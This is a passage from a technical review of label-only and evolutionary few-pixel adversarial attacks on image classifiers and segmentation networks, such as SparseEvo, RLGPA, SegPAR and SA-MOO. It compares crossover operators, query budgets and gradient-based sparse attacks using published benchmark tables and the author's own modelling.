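| Attack | Queries | SparseEvo | Pointwise | PGD₀ (full access) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
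| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 500 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 2,000 | 26 | 805 | 72 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 5,000 | 40 | 60 | 25 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 20,000 | 381 | 50,051 | 306 |

In one targeted attack, changing 78 of 50,176 pixels made the classifier label a traffic light as a street sign. The median was 381 pixels, so this example shows what the attack can do on a favourable image.

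Pointwise's reported result on targeted ImageNet attacks, with 99.75% of pixels still changed, is mostly due to its slow speed and the way changed pixels are counted. Pointwise restores one colour value per query, and a pixel counts as changed until all three of its values are restored. If 20,000 queries restore 20,000 of the 150,528 values at random, only about 0.23% of pixels are fully restored, leaving 99.77% changed. This almost exactly matches the reported figure, so Pointwise was probably succeeding on nearly every query until it reached the query limit.

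Vo and colleagues also tested Pointwise with larger steps, changing values in groups. With groups of eight values, an average of 35% of the pixels were still changed after 20,000 queries, compared with 1% for SparseEvo. Groups of 128 did best at 1,000 queries, groups of 32 at 8,000 and groups of eight at 20,000.

Adapting a dense label-only attack worked even less well. Vo and colleagues modified HopSkipJump, a faster successor to the Boundary Attack, to keep only its most useful changes after each step. But the next dense step altered the whole image again, and after 20,000 queries on CIFAR-10 the attack still changed 94% of the pixels on average.

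SparseEvo's lead over PGD₀ on CIFAR-10 is weaker evidence than it seems. Vo and colleagues point out that PGD₀ is only an approximation, so its results don't show the limit of what an attacker with full access to the model can do. In a later test on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, part of the 2026 work on RLGPA described below, PGD₀ needed to change a median of 1.6% of the image for targeted attacks, compared with 7.0% in the 2022 experiment and 2.5% for SparseEvo.

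### Transformers and convolutional networks

Vo and colleagues were the first to run a label-only few-pixel attack on a vision transformer. They compared the transformer with the ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet images. The table shows how often SparseEvo failed to find a successful change within the pixel limit, so higher numbers mean a more robust network.

| Attack | Pixel limit | Queries | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
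|---|---|---|---|---|
| untargeted | 100 | 2,000 | 20% | 45% |
| untargeted | 100 | 5,000 | 17% | 35% |
| untargeted | 200 | 2,000 | 5% | 25% |
| untargeted | 200 | 5,000 | 0% | 7% |
| targeted | 1,003 | 10,000 | 66.8% | 20% |
| targeted | 1,003 | 20,000 | 2.2% | 2.4% |

Vo and colleagues conclude that the transformer appears less susceptible, which fits the untargeted results. But in targeted attacks, the transformer was by far the easier network to fool with 10,000 queries, and the difference disappeared with 20,000.

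The untargeted difference was not consistent across experiments either. In *RLGPA*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) ran SparseEvo on 200 ImageNet images with 5,000 queries. It fooled the transformer on 93% of the images and the ResNet-50 on 72%, changing at most 0.5% of each image. σ-zero, a newer gradient-based attack with full access to the model, fooled both networks on every image while changing at most 0.1%. Which architecture is easier to fool therefore seems to depend mainly on the attack and its budget.

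### RLGPA: learning what to restore next

RLGPA, published in November 2026, also starts from a misclassified image and only removes changes. It addresses the problem that appeared with the enlarged Pointwise steps, where large groups work early and small ones late. It divides the remaining changes into groups, tests up to 32 groups with one query each, and then forms new ones. A small neural network chooses how to form the groups. It is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward based mainly on the share of the tested changes that each choice removes, and it carries its experience from one attacked image to the next.

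The network picks a group size of 0.1%, 0.2% or 0.4% of the remaining changes and one of three orders for testing. The first order starts with the faintest changes. The second forms random groups and starts with those that have the strongest changes. The third uses a record of how often each change was part of a successful or a failed restoration, whereas SparseEvo makes no use of failed children. Since a successful restoration removes the change permanently, the third order amounts to trying the changes with the fewest failures first.

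RLGPA has better published results than SparseEvo with full query budgets. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with 2,000 queries, RLGPA succeeded in 61% of cases while changing at most 1% of the image, compared with 25% for SparseEvo. On ImageNet, with 20,000 queries and a limit of 0.5%, RLGPA succeeded in 75.5% of cases on the ResNet-50 and 73.0% on the transformer, compared with 29.0% and 15.5% for SparseEvo.

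These percentages measure slightly different things. RLGPA restores red, green and blue values separately and counts the share of values that remain changed, while SparseEvo restores whole pixels. So a pixel with one changed value counts as a third of a pixel for RLGPA. The table converts the medians on the two ResNets into counts and shows how many pixels RLGPA's changes could occupy.

| Attack | Queries | SparseEvo, pixels | RLGPA, colour values | RLGPA, possible pixels |
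|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 500 | 22 | 8 | 3 to 8 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 1,000 | 22 | 267 | 89 to 267 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 2,000 | 19 | 26 | 9 to 26 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 5,000 | 115 | 60 | 20 to 60 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 10,000 | 1,380 | 1,746 | 582 to 1,746 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 20,000 | 351 | 512 | 171 to 512 |

In the untargeted attacks, RLGPA changed fewer pixels than SparseEvo, regardless of how RLGPA's changes were distributed. But SparseEvo did much worse in these runs than in 2022, when its medians were 5 and 40 pixels, and RLGPA's advantage over those earlier results is uncertain. In the targeted attacks with full budgets, it is unclear which method changed fewer pixels.

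At half the budget, SparseEvo did better on targeted CIFAR-10 attacks, succeeding within 5% of the image in 90% of cases, compared with 24% for RLGPA. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to RLGPA's learning, which improves as it attacks more images. Step size is a simpler explanation. In its 2022 settings, SparseEvo restores 1% of the mask at a time on targeted CIFAR-10 attacks, several times more than RLGPA. It restores only 0.1% at a time on ImageNet, where RLGPA was already ahead by its own measure at half the budget.

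Zhou and colleagues also tested how much the learning contributes, using 100 targeted attacks on CIFAR-10:

| Version of RLGPA | Median changed values |
|---|---|
| complete | 24.5 |
| always tests the changes with the fewest failures first | 25.5 |
| learned order, fixed group size | 25.5 |
| learned order, random group size | 26.5 |
| fixed schedule | 30.5 |
| untrained network | 122.5 |
| groups never re-formed | 128 |

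The complete version was not significantly better than either the fixed schedule or the single fixed rule in the second row. Learning the group size also brought no significant gain. The network learns something useful, because a trained one far outperforms an untrained one, but a hand-written rule could work about as well. Most of the result comes from forming new groups as the changes disappear and remembering which restorations failed.

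Learned scheduling outperforms SparseEvo in the published figures for full query budgets, but this does not show that an attacker needs learning instead of evolution, because an evolutionary search could use the same record of failures to choose its mutations. Researchers also continue to develop evolutionary label-only attacks. *MLA-CoE* (2026) uses co-evolution against classifiers that give an image several labels, and criticises traditional evolutionary strategies for needing many queries and converging slowly.

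### Segmentation: when labels do show progress

A segmentation network labels every pixel of an image, for example as road, car or person. An attacker who sees only these labels can measure partial progress by counting how many have changed, and so does not need to start from a misclassified image. *SegPAR* (Song, Go and colleagues, August 2026) takes advantage of this. It adds pixel changes to the original image, using reinforcement learning to choose their positions and colours separately for each predicted class. The reward is the net increase in the number of mislabelled pixels.

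To compare it with SparseEvo, Song and colleagues had to redefine success. Their version of SparseEvo restores pixels only while the share of mislabelled pixels stays above a threshold. Both attacks had 1,000 queries per image and aimed to change about 5% of the pixels. The table shows the average overlap between predicted and true regions on 100 Cityscapes street scenes, with the share of changed pixels in brackets. A perfect prediction has an overlap of 1.

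| Network | No attack | SparseEvo | SegPAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3 (convolutional) | 0.798 | 0.228 (5.43%) | 0.101 (3.33%) |
| PSPNet (convolutional) | 0.793 | 0.246 (4.50%) | 0.057 (3.53%) |
| SegFormer (transformer) | 0.802 | 0.602 (5.30%) | 0.341 (3.96%) |
| SETR (transformer) | 0.780 | 0.602 (5.71%) | 0.481 (3.89%) |

SegPAR was also more effective with fewer changed pixels on the other two datasets and on adversarially trained networks. The small query budget puts SparseEvo at a disadvantage, because it has to use its queries to shrink a large change.

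Reinforcement learning explains only part of SegPAR's lead. When Song and colleagues had Sparse-RS, a random search, maximise the same count of mislabelled pixels, it lowered the overlap to 0.152 on DeepLabv3 and 0.139 on PSPNet while changing 4.87% of the pixels. It beat SparseEvo with both networks on all three image collections and came fairly close to SegPAR on two of them. A simple search that adds pixels can therefore do better than an evolutionary search that removes them when partial progress is visible in the labels.

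## Crossover: combining two sets of pixels

A population-based search uses queries on candidates that a single-candidate search such as Sparse-RS never evaluates. Crossover is the main way to benefit from these extra queries, because it can combine useful pixel changes from different candidates. Whether it does this well in a few-pixel attack depends on how the operator combines the two parents and how different they are.

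### Crossover on whole perturbations

The simplest operators store a perturbation as a grid the size of the image, with zeros at the unchanged pixels. In POBA-GA, Chen and colleagues draw a random grid B of zeros and ones and make two children from parents A₁ and A₂:

child 1 = B ⊙ A₁ + (1 − B) ⊙ A₂

child 2 = (1 − B) ⊙ A₁ + B ⊙ A₂

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. This is uniform crossover, in which each pixel of the first child comes from one parent or the other, and the second child gets the other parent's pixel. The genetic attack in *Realizing Quantum Adversarial Defense on a Trapped-ion Quantum Processor* (2025) works the same way. It copies both parents and swaps each pixel between the copies with a probability of one half.

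*Efficient uniform designs for multi-wave computer experiments* (2013) describes both uniform and one-point crossover. One-point crossover cuts both parents at the same random place and joins the first part of one to the second part of the other. If the grid is written out row by row, the child gets the top of one perturbation and the bottom of the other. Neighbouring pixels in a row then usually stay together, while uniform crossover separates them half the time.

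In GenAttack, Alzantot and colleagues take each of the child's values from the first parent with probability F₁/(F₁ + F₂), where F₁ and F₂ are the parents' fitnesses. Fitness is the logarithm of the target class's probability minus the logarithm of the other classes' total probability. It is negative until the target passes 50%, and by then the attack has already succeeded. Both fitnesses are therefore negative throughout the search, and the formula gives the worse parent the higher probability. If the target's probability is 27% for one parent and 5% for the other, the child takes about a quarter of its values from the better one. The program may differ from the printed formula, but the paper includes no test that would reveal this bias.

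Uniform crossover can change the number of modified pixels. If two parents each change 20 different pixels, each child inherits 20 of the 40 on average, but the actual number varies. With a budget of 20, one child is over the budget and the other is under it in 87% of pairs. An attacker can discard the surplus pixels at random, but this may remove useful ones.

*Adversarial Attacks on Brain-Inspired Hyperdimensional Computing-Based Classifiers* (2020) limits the number of changes with "critical gene crossover". The child starts as a copy of the first parent. The attack smooths this copy by taking the maximum over two-by-two blocks, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, and blends in the second parent only where the result exceeds a threshold. Mutation changes only these same pixels. The threshold selects bright areas, which may not be the areas that most affect the classifier, and blending creates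 intermediate values that were not tested in either parent.

### Lists of pixels combine badly

The one-pixel attack has no crossover. Several of its successors, such as the attacks by Botocan and colleagues, add crossover but keep the ordered list of positions and colours. The same set of pixels can be listed in many orders, which already interferes with differential evolution's arithmetic. This also causes problems for crossover if it matches the first pixel in one parent's list with the first pixel in the other's.

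Two parents can make the same changes to pixels P and Q but list them in opposite orders. If a child takes its first entry from the parent that lists P first and its second entry from the other, it gets P twice and loses Q, which is half of the changes, even though both parents produce the same image. When two parents make the same 20 pixel changes, listed in random order, uniform crossover loses 4.75 of them on average, because each pixel has a one-quarter probability of being lost unless it is in the same position in both lists.

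Averaging is worse because it acts more like a mutation of the positions than an exchange of good pixels. In DEceit, Ghosh and colleagues average each parent with a mutated candidate, so the positions (4, 4) and (28, 28) produce (16, 16), a pixel that neither contained. Sorting both lists by position would remove the duplicate orderings, but one extra pixel near the start of one list would still shift every later entry out of alignment.

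Graph colouring has the same difficulty. The task is to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same colour, and swapping two colours' names does not change the solution. The crossover operator GPX, which *Variations on Memetic Algorithms for Graph Coloring Problems* (2014) analyses, therefore passes on whole groups of points that share a colour, largest first, regardless of the colours' names. The equivalent for pixels is to treat each candidate as a set of pixels.

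### SA-MOO's exchange

SA-MOO does this. Let M₁ and M₂ be the parents' sets of k pixels. To make the first child, Williams and Li find U = M₂ \ M₁, the pixels that only the second parent changes. They drop a random set A from M₁ and add an equally large random set B from U, together with the second parent's colour changes:

M₁′ = (M₁ \ A) ∪ B, with |A| = |B| = min(p_c k, |U|).

The same procedure with the parents reversed produces the second child. The count stays at k because none of the added pixels was already in the set. The operator swaps in pixels from another candidate instead of from the whole image. With k = 24 and p_c = 0.1, it exchanges about two pixels.

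A weakness of this crossover is that it can drop pixels that both parents share, which uniform crossover always keeps. If two parents share 20 of their 24 pixels, on average five out of six dropped pixels are shared.

Williams and Li ran SA-MOO with and without crossover on two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks:

| Network and attack | Success, with crossover | Success, mutation only | Pixels changed, with crossover | Pixels changed, mutation only |
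|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, untargeted | 84.4% | 84.4% | 15.02 | 15.02 |
| Second, untargeted | 76.9% | 76.9% | 15.28 | 15.28 |
| First, targeted | 44.2% | 44.2% | 18.37 | 18.39 |
| Second, targeted | 39.1% | 39.1% | 18.82 | 18.81 |

These attacks use 1,000 images, and even two runs of the same random search would normally differ on a few of them. Exact agreement in all four rows is therefore hard to explain unless the table contains a mistake, or both versions used the same random numbers and crossover almost never changed a candidate.

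Crossover probably had few pixels to exchange, because SA-MOO's two candidates soon become nearly identical. If they share 23 of their 24 pixels, U contains one pixel, so crossover can move only that one, and if they are identical, crossover does nothing. Mutation then replaces more pixels before the attacker runs the classifier, so it can spoil a good exchange before its effect is measured. The experiment is good evidence that crossover is unnecessary in SA-MOO, but weak evidence about crossover between candidates that differ more.

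### SparseEvo's recombination stops early

SparseEvo combines three masks, in which a 1 marks a changed pixel. Vo and colleagues write the operator as

v_child = v_best ⊙ UniformCrossover(v_j, v_q),

where v_best is the best mask and v_j and v_q are two others, picked at random. A pixel stays changed only if the best mask has a 1 there and so does whichever of the other two supplied that bit. The operator can restore original pixels but never add changes.

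Vo and colleagues chose the three-way operator because ordinary crossover makes poor progress in the first population, whose masks all come from the same starting mask. In a targeted attack on CIFAR-10, each of these masks has four restored pixels. Uniform crossover between two of them gives a child with four restored pixels on average, no better than its parents. The three-way operator keeps the best mask's four and adds about four more. On ImageNet, each mask begins with 200 restored pixels and the first recombination adds about 200, while mutation at the published rate adds only about 50. The attacker has already found each group of restorations harmless by itself, so there is some reason to expect them to be harmless together.

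The advantage is temporary because every successful child is a copy of the best mask with some 1s removed. In a population of ten, nine successes are enough to replace every original mask except the first best one. From then on, every other mask contains all the 1s of the best mask, so multiplying the best mask by any mixture of them leaves it unchanged. SparseEvo then becomes a single-candidate search that restores random pixels.

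This also limits how much recombination can contribute. It can only restore pixels that one of the nine other original masks had restored. That is at most 36 of the 1,024 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 1,800 of the 50,176 on ImageNet, under 4% in both cases. In a targeted attack, where almost every pixel starts changed, mutation has to restore any others. Recombination may matter more in untargeted attacks that start from a few specks, because 36 pixels can then be a large part of the mask.

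Vo and colleagues tested the operator on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in untargeted attacks, with ten candidates and a mutation rate of 1%. Combining the best mask with two random ones needed fewer queries than combining three random ones, though they show this only as a curve, without numbers. A child that starts from a random mask loses some of the restorations that the best mask already has, so that version should be slower whether or not recombination is useful. The comparison therefore supports starting from the best mask, but it doesn't show whether the other two masks help, because both versions use recombination.

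### What a second parent costs

Crossover should help if pixels act almost independently. If one candidate contains five helpful pixels and another contains five different ones, combining them should be easier than finding five more by chance. This is plausible because the measured effects of single swaps are close to additive, but the attacker also has to use queries to find the second candidate.

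The calculation below extends the additive model and does not come from any of the papers. As before, 50 of the image's 1,024 pixels are helpful, and the attack may change 20 pixels, ten of which must be helpful for it to succeed. Mutation alone takes about 300 steps, 117 to find the first five helpful pixels and 183 to find the other five.

Now suppose that two separate searches each stop at five helpful pixels, with no pixel in common. The attacker repeatedly drops a random pixel from the first candidate, adds a random one from the second, and keeps the change if the margin falls. After i helpful pixels have moved across, the chance that the next exchange helps is

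(15 − i)/20 × (5 − i)/(20 − i).

The five transfers take 5.3, 6.8, 9.2, 14.2 and 29.1 steps on average, or 65 in total, far fewer than 183. But finding the second parent takes another 117 steps, so the whole attack takes 117 + 117 + 65 = 299 steps, practically the same as mutation alone. An attacker who can run the two searches in parallel may finish sooner but won't save queries.

The parents may also have found some of the same pixels. Two independent searches share at least one of their five helpful pixels 42% of the time, and mutation must then supply the missing ones. Averaged over all possible overlaps, crossover takes 316 steps, slightly more than mutation alone.

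The result changes when helpful pixels are harder to find. The next table shows the same calculation for other cases. In every case, the required pixels are split equally between the two parents, and the result is averaged over the overlaps.

| Helpful pixels in the image | Needed | Colours that work at each | Steps, mutation alone | Steps, two parents and crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | all | 300 | 316 |
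| 50 | 10 | one in eight | 2,400 | 2,110 |
| 50 | 20 | all | 2,070 | 1,660 |
| 20 | 20 | all | 32,050 | 31,150 |

Crossover saves queries when finding the second half of the pixels from scratch takes far fewer queries than adding them to the first half. In the first row, starting from scratch saves 65 steps, but the transfers take just as many. In the second row, every new pixel takes eight times as long to find because the search must also find a working colour. A pixel taken from the other parent already has one, so the transfers still take only about 65 steps when the parents share no helpful pixels. In the third row, the last few swaps are very slow because almost every pixel in the support is worth keeping, and crossover avoids some of these swaps. In the last row, the parents share five of their ten helpful pixels on average, and finding the missing ones by mutation takes most of the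 time.

The model makes several assumptions that favour crossover. It assumes that the attacker stops each parent at exactly the right point and returns to mutation as soon as the partner has no more helpful pixels to contribute. A real attacker can't tell when that is. The model also treats all helpful pixels as equal, but any search probably finds the strong ones first, so two real parents would share more pixels than the model assumes.

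The size of the exchange also matters. If a child takes a random 20 of the parents' 40 pixels, it has a 36% chance of containing more helpful pixels than either parent, but only about a one in 4,600 chance of containing all ten helpful pixels. Large exchanges can therefore bring quick gains early on, but small ones are needed to collect the last few helpful pixels.

The model leaves out one possible benefit of crossover, because a greedy search never gets stuck in the model. On real networks, two short runs often broke more images than one long run, so different starting points lead to different useful supports. Crossover might combine two stuck candidates into one that neither could reach by single swaps. It might also produce a child worse than both, if the pixels in each support work only together.

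### Other tests of crossover

The remaining papers on attacks come close to testing crossover but always change something else too. Chen and colleagues varied P_c, the probability that a pair of parents in POBA-GA is crossed, and found that fitness improved faster with higher values. They explain that mutation is so rare that a child made without crossover is usually a copy of its parent and wastes a query. With P_c = 0.5, about half of the queries would go to copies. The experiment therefore compares crossover with doing nothing, but the relevant comparison is with spending the same queries on mutation.

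POBA-GA contains some of the better evidence that crossover can drive an attack. On ImageNet, its formula mutates a child with a probability of 0.001. A run of about 3,700 queries would include about four mutated children, and many runs would reach their first success, after roughly 500 queries, without any. Nearly all the progress must have come from selecting and recombining the initial noise. That noise covers 10% to 30% of the pixels, so each parent carries thousands of small effects and a child can easily inherit a slightly better mixture. Crossover has much less to combine in a few-pixel attack, which changes only a few dozen pixels.

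DEceit's tests do not isolate the effect of crossover either. Ghosh and colleagues compared differential evolution with a genetic algorithm based on GenAttack's and with CMA-ES, which samples candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and adjusts its shape. Differential evolution fooled the network most often, and adding rules that switch the scale factor and the mutation formula helped further. However, the three methods differ in how they produce and select candidates, and every version of DEceit uses crossover.

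The improved crossover in *An Improved Genetic Algorithm and Its Application in Neural Network Adversarial Attack* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) requires many more evaluations, which is easy to overlook. It tries every possible cut point between two parents, evaluates each resulting child and keeps the best. The attack builds black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels from scratch, instead of changing a few pixels, and evolves them until a digit classifier assigns them a chosen label with high confidence. Each crossover takes 784 evaluations, so a generation of 100 children needs 78,400, nearly twice the whole budget of the one-pixel attack.

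Yang and colleagues report faster convergence than a simple genetic algorithm, but they gave all methods the same number of generations, not evaluations. On test functions with 30 variables, their method could evaluate 30 children for every one the simple algorithm did. They also changed the mutation operator, so the results do not show whether the new crossover would be worth the extra evaluations.

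Comparisons between kinds of crossover also don't establish how well it works on sets of pixels. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) reports that two-point crossover, which swaps the segment between two cuts, did better in preliminary runs than one-point crossover or averaging. That attack evolves the input of an image generator, a list of numbers that don't correspond to individual pixels, so the ranking may not hold for pixels. In their 2026 search for universal perturbations, Wang and colleagues lower the probabilities of crossover and mutation together as the run proceeds, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated.

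### Building blocks and the headless chicken

Researchers in evolutionary computation have argued about crossover for decades. The classic explanation for why it should work is the building-block hypothesis, which goes back to John Holland's work in the 1970s. According to this hypothesis, a genetic algorithm finds short, useful pieces of a solution in different candidates and combines them through crossover.

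In the early 1990s, Melanie Mitchell, Stephanie Forrest and Holland designed the "Royal Road" functions to display this process. A string of zeros and ones gains fitness for each block that is entirely correct, and these gains are added together. A search that randomly mutated a single candidate needed only about a tenth as many evaluations as the genetic algorithm. One reason was hitchhiking, in which wrong bits next to a good block spread through the population with it and displaced correct bits elsewhere. Useless pixels can spread in the same way, and each one takes up part of the pixel budget in a few-pixel attack.

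Researchers in runtime theory, the mathematical study of how many steps an algorithm needs on average, have since found cases where crossover does help. Thomas Jansen and Ingo Wegener gave an early proof in 1999 for "jump" functions, on which a search improves easily until it reaches a gap that mutation can cross only by changing all the right bits at once. Crossover can get across by combining two candidates at the edge of the gap that have different bits wrong. Their proof assumes that crossover is very rare, so that mutation has time to keep the candidates different.

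Dirk Sudholt later proved that crossover also helps on the simplest additive problem, in which fitness is the number of 1s in a string. It makes the search about twice as fast as the best search using only standard mutation. A mutation that corrects one bit and spoils another doesn't raise fitness by itself, but uniform crossover with the original has a one-in-four chance of keeping the correction without the damage. This twofold speedup is modest, in line with the small differences in the additive pixel model. The jump functions are closer to a stuck attack, where the possible gain is much larger.

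Both results depend on parents that differ in some respects but not all. *Variations on Memetic Algorithms for Graph Coloring Problems* reaches a similar conclusion by experiment. Its algorithm, HEAD, has only two candidates, like SA-MOO, but improves each in a long separate search before crossing them. It found better colourings in less time than the older population method HEA. The paper reports that crossover can destroy a solution's structure and works better when the parents are not too far apart. A pixel attack could copy this schedule, although two pixel sets grown from independent random starts may have almost nothing in common.

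A search with crossover may beat one without it only because crossover changes many parts of a candidate at once, and any large random change might have worked as well. In 1995, Terry Jones proposed a test for this called "headless chicken" crossover, which keeps the operator the same but replaces the second parent with a new random candidate. If the search does just as well with this replacement, the original crossover is acting only as a large mutation.

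*Evolving A-Type Artificial Neural Networks* (2011) applies the test to networks of simple logic units. Real crossover outperformed the headless version on both benchmark tasks, so the second parent contributed something there. The result can differ from problem to problem, and some designers use the headless version on purpose. *Learning Expressive Linkage Rules using Genetic Programming* (2012), which evolves rules for matching database records, crosses a rule with a random one instead of using a separate mutation operator.

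### An experiment at equal queries

If the second parent in SA-MOO's operator is a random set of pixels with random colours, the operator drops some pixels and adds as many random ones, which is the same as a swap. Comparing real crossover with headless crossover therefore also compares crossover with mutation of the same size, provided that no further mutation follows.

An attacker could run two independent swap searches on each image, for 1,000 queries each, and save both supports. From the better support, the search would then continue for another 1,000 queries in four ways:

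- It exchanges pixels with the other saved support.
- It exchanges the same number of pixels with a fresh random support.
- It exchanges the same number with a support evolved on a different image.
- It makes ordinary swaps on the usual shrinking schedule.

A fifth search would use all 3,000 queries on a single candidate from the start. Every version should use the same acceptance rule. The researcher should test exchanges of one pixel, a few pixels and half the perturbed pixels, and record how many pixels the two parents share.

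If the first version beats the second, the partner holds useful information. The support from another image shows whether that information is specific to the image under attack. Some positions and colours, such as bright pixels near the centre, may work on many images, and crossover would then be spreading a general preference instead of combining two solutions to the same problem. The single long search shows whether the partner justified its 1,000 queries. In the additive model, a one-pixel exchange between parents that each have five different helpful pixels has a 19% chance of improving the candidate, compared with 3.4% for a random swap, but the total number of queries is about the same. Real crossover could therefore pass the headless chicken test easily without saving any queries.

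The comparison needs many images because the differences may be small. If two versions disagree on 10% of the images, roughly 870 images are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of three percentage points in success rate. All versions should attack the same images, including those that the first two searches failed to break, because crossover can help most when a search is stuck.

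## Comparison with random search, gradient attacks and exact verification

An attacker could spend the same queries on a random search that keeps a single candidate instead of a population, or follow the gradient if they have full access to the network. Published comparisons of these methods often vary more than the search method, so differences in their results may not be due to the search method alone.

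### What a fair comparison keeps equal

Two attacks are comparable if they have the same access to the classifier, attack the same network on the same images, and may change the same number of pixels to the same range of colours. For example, SparseEvo can only copy colours from its starting image, while Sparse-RS can give a pixel any of the eight extreme colours, so a difference in their results may come from the available colours rather than the search method.

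A fair comparison also requires giving the attacks equal compute budgets, measured in the same unit. Each step of a gradient-based attack runs the network forward to get the scores and then backward to get the gradient. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* counts the backward run as two forward runs, so 10,000 gradient steps count as 30,000 queries.

Finally, the attacks being compared should have the same goal. Some search for a change that fools the classifier within a fixed pixel budget, while others search for the smallest change that fools it, which may exceed the budget.

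The results of even a fair comparison may not hold in other settings. In tests of dense attacks, *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* found that consensus-based optimisation beat similar methods in the easier settings but came last in targeted attacks on ImageNet.

### SA-MOO against four other attacks

Williams and Li compared SA-MOO, their two-candidate evolutionary attack, with an adapted Sparse-RS and three attacks that have full access to the network. Of these three, SAPF treats the choice of pixels as a mixed-integer optimisation problem. The Homotopy attack penalises the number of changed pixels and adjusts the penalty's weight during the search. GreedyFool changes pixels with large gradients, then restores any that aren't needed for the attack to succeed.

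Every attack could make up to 1,000 queries per image on CIFAR-10 and 5,000 on ImageNet. SA-MOO and Sparse-RS could each change up to 24 pixels per image on CIFAR-10 and 150 on ImageNet. The table gives success rates, with the average number of changed pixels in brackets. The CIFAR-10 network is adversarially trained and the ImageNet network is an ordinary ResNet-50.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, targeted | CIFAR-10, untargeted | ImageNet, untargeted |
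|---|---|---|---|
| SA-MOO | 44.2% (18) | 84.4% (15) | 97.6% (131) |
| Sparse-RS, adapted | 44.2% (21) | 83.5% (21) | 96.9% (134) |
| SAPF | 7.4% (70) | 49.2% (58) | 92.7% (4,734) |
| Homotopy | 13.8% (141) | 23.2% (73) | 86.4% (906) |
| GreedyFool | 2.4% (1,001) | 16.5% (1,000) | 41.2% (1,721) |

SA-MOO and Sparse-RS succeeded about equally often, and their success rates differed by at most about two percentage points on any ImageNet network. SA-MOO changed fewer pixels, and its changes were 17% to 44% smaller in ℓ2 norm in the three tests in the table.

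The smaller changes do not clearly show that evolution helped. The adapted Sparse-RS used the same ranking rules and could also leave colour values unchanged, and SA-MOO did equally well without crossover. The remaining possible explanations are the second candidate and the size of the swaps. Williams and Li had tuned the swap size for SA-MOO on this CIFAR-10 network, but ran Sparse-RS with its original settings.

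The poor results of the three gradient-based attacks are weak evidence against using gradients. Williams and Li note that such methods assume a large number of queries, and 1,000 may be too few for them to finish. The attacks also had no fixed pixel budget, which should have made it easier for them to fool the classifier but means that they were solving a different problem.

GreedyFool's results are especially odd. On CIFAR-10, it changed nearly all of the 1,024 pixels, with an average ℓ2 size of about 0.1, which is less than one brightness step per pixel. In *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, GreedyFool fooled a ResNet-50 on every ImageNet picture while changing about 13% of the pixels by at most ten brightness steps, so its 41.2% success rate on the same type of network probably reflects the settings or the query limit.

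### Newer gradient attacks

Gradient-based attacks have improved considerably since then. *σ-zero* (2024) deals with the fact that the ℓ0 size has no useful gradient by replacing it with the sum of

xᵢ² / (xᵢ² + σ)

over all colour values, where xᵢ is the change to value i and σ is a small positive number. With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. The sum is therefore close to the number of clearly changed values, but it varies smoothly. The attack lowers the margin until the classifier gives a wrong label, then reduces the sum, and returns to the margin if the label becomes correct again.

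*Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) presents an attack with a fixed budget of k pixels. The attack stores a colour change and a score for every pixel, and applies the changes only at the k pixels with the highest scores. Each step uses the gradient to adjust both the colour changes and the scores. Small adjustments often leave the same k pixels selected, so the attack draws new random scores if the selection hasn't changed for three steps. One version updates the colour changes only at the selected pixels. The other updates them everywhere, so that a pixel already has a useful colour change when the attack selects it.

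The choice of gradient attack can matter more than whether an attack uses gradients. Zhong and Liu tested several attacks with a budget of 20 pixels on a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist small ℓ2 changes. The network's robust accuracy was 55.0% under SparseFool, 17.2% under PGD₀ and 5.8% under the better version of sparse-PGD. Sparse-RS, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 10.5%. An evolutionary attack could therefore easily beat SparseFool and still be much weaker than the best gradient attack.

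### Why the standard test includes a random search

Sparse-AutoAttack, also by Zhong and Liu, runs both versions of sparse-PGD and then Sparse-RS, with 10,000 steps each. Each attack runs only on images that the earlier ones failed to break.

Zhong and Liu keep Sparse-RS because the other two attacks rely on gradients, which can be misleading. This problem is worst on networks trained against sparse-PGD itself. On one of these, sTRADES, sparse-PGD left 81.7% of the test images correctly classified, but Sparse-RS left only 61.8%. Sparse-PGD moves to its next candidate even if the margin has not improved, so a bad gradient can move it to a worse one. Sparse-RS avoids this problem because it chooses its swaps without using gradients and checks each one on the real network.

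The only query-based attacks in Zhong and Liu's comparison were Sparse-RS, which has no population, and CornerSearch, which tests pixels individually before combining the best ones. They therefore did not test whether an evolutionary attack would break images that the other three attacks miss. SA-MOO and Sparse-RS have similar success rates, so SA-MOO could probably replace Sparse-RS without much loss, but this similarity is no reason to expect an improvement.

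### Combining gradients with random search

A single run of GRS, the November 2026 swap search that uses the gradient to propose swaps and the real margin to accept them, usually roughly matches or beats the full three-attack test. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compared the two in 18 main settings, 13 on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet. GRS was within one percentage point of the full test or stronger in 17 of them, and significantly stronger in eight. The table shows robust accuracies, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

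| Network | Pixels | Better sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | All three | GRS | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 5 | 8.7% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 26.7% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against small ℓ∞ changes | 20 | 9.4% | 7.2% | 6.3% | 4.6% | 23.3% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against small ℓ2 changes | 20 | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 26.9% |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | 20 | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% | 85.8% |
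| ImageNet, ordinary | 50 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 5.7% |
| ImageNet transformer, trained against small ℓ∞ changes | 50 | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% | 37.2% |

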